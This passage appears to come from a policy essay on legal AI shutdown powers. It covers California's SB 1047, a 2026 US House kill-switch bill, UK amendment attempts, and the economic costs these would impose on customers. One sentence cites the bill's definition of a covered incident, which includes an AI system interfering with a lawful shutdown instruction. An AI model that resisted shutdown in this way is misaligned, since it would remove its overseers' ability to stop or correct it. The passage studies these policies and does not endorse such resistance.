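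For an open-weight model on the customer's own hardware, *q* and *r* are both zero for the developer. If the customer rents computers instead, the cloud company can disconnect them. Licence checks inside AI chips would also create a new switch if governments ever required them.

### Shutdown duties in law

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to fully shut down very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. This requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so no one would have had to recall published weights. Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, feared that powerful models could soon cause catastrophes. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a version of the argument by analogy when she warned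 that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if someone could shut them down.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but includes no shutdown requirement.

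Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would require some companies to be able to stop an AI system, suspend particular users or end all access. The bill would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply only to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

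The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident" and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down. A failure of corrigibility would therefore be grounds for using the developer's switch. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

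A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the court that ruled on Anthropic. The company would have to notify its customers where practicable, but the bill gives customers no right to appeal, even though some could lose more than the company.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington non-profit, told Computer Weekly that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes the emergency power as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill is narrower, because the department must first find that an incident has occurred, though the incident need not have hurt anyone. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes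 Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an order could interrupt businesses that rely on the model. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The MP Alex Sobel put forward a proposal titled *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It would have let ministers close data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment in the House of Lords, arguing that the government lacked clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown.

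The UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch within weeks. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) quotes its reply that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar warning about AI created in the United States. Foreign development is a good reason to doubt that a British switch would be enough, but a weaker reason to do without one, because stopping a faulty system in a British data centre could still protect the hospitals or power grids connected to it.

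An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes a more practical objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent itself. The executive would rather revoke the passwords and network access of the system at fault. The objection is strong against closing a whole data centre but weak against suspending a single model.

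Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the Lords amendment. He told ITPro that foreign suppliers already held an effective kill switch over British infrastructure (*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Boost would gain business if British customers left those suppliers, but the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports his claim in the case of hosted models.

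On 19 October the UK government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would let ministers inspect foreign developers, require tests of their models and penalise developers that refuse. Miller, whose company HelmGuard uses AI agents, thinks the amendment does too little, because it lets the government gather information only after an agent has caused an incident. Neither Smith nor Miller describes a power to shut a model down.

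### Whether a duty on every supplier removes the penalty

If every American developer of hosted models had to keep a shutdown capability, none would lose customers to the others by keeping it. But the rule might prevent some useful sales. The AI Kill Switch Act has no explicit exception for copies on a customer's isolated network, so it is unclear whether a developer could still supply a model that it cannot reach, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon.

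The Act would not apply to a company that published model weights but offered no hosted service. It could cover foreign developers that earned enough, but American officials would struggle to enforce an order abroad. Customers who disliked the switch could therefore move to an open-weight model, and Reiners expects many Europeans to find the Chinese ones attractive. He reports that the EU's most senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get it. He considers European fears of a kill switch overblown, because Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies, but he thinks a guarantee would help keep them as customers.

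The history of encryption partly supports this concern. Solicitors Journal reports that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Free software spread it around the world anyway, and the rules disadvantaged American companies with little benefit to security. AI models are easier to control for now, because the most capable ones usually run on data-centre hardware and their developers offer them only over a network. That difference will shrink if open models that run on cheaper hardware continue to improve.

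Legislators could cover open-weight models by placing the shutdown duty on data centres, as Sobel proposed. A British data centre could then have to stop an open-weight model as readily as a hosted one, which would remove much of the open model's advantage for customers who rent large computers in Britain. The duty would not cover models running abroad or on a company's own small servers.

A national duty might also lead developers to delay new models in the country that imposes it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. These decisions had other causes, since neither Britain nor the EU had a duty like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but they show that developers sometimes treat markets differently.

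The remaining penalty depends on how much the law changes customers' expectations. Suppose it raises the chance of a cut-off that they expect from 2 to 3 percent a year. A company that would lose €400,000 in a cut-off then faces an extra expected cost of €4,000 a year, which would matter only if it already found the hosted and open-weight models almost equally attractive. For a company that would lose €5 million, the extra expected cost is €50,000 a year.

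A well-designed law could even lower the risk. Reiners describes the June suspension as a hasty use of export controls, the only tool the administration had. If officials had been able to restrict only the faulty capability, foreign customers might have kept the rest of the service. But the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the export controls in place. To reassure foreign customers, Congress would also have to limit when an administration could use those controls to cut off their access.
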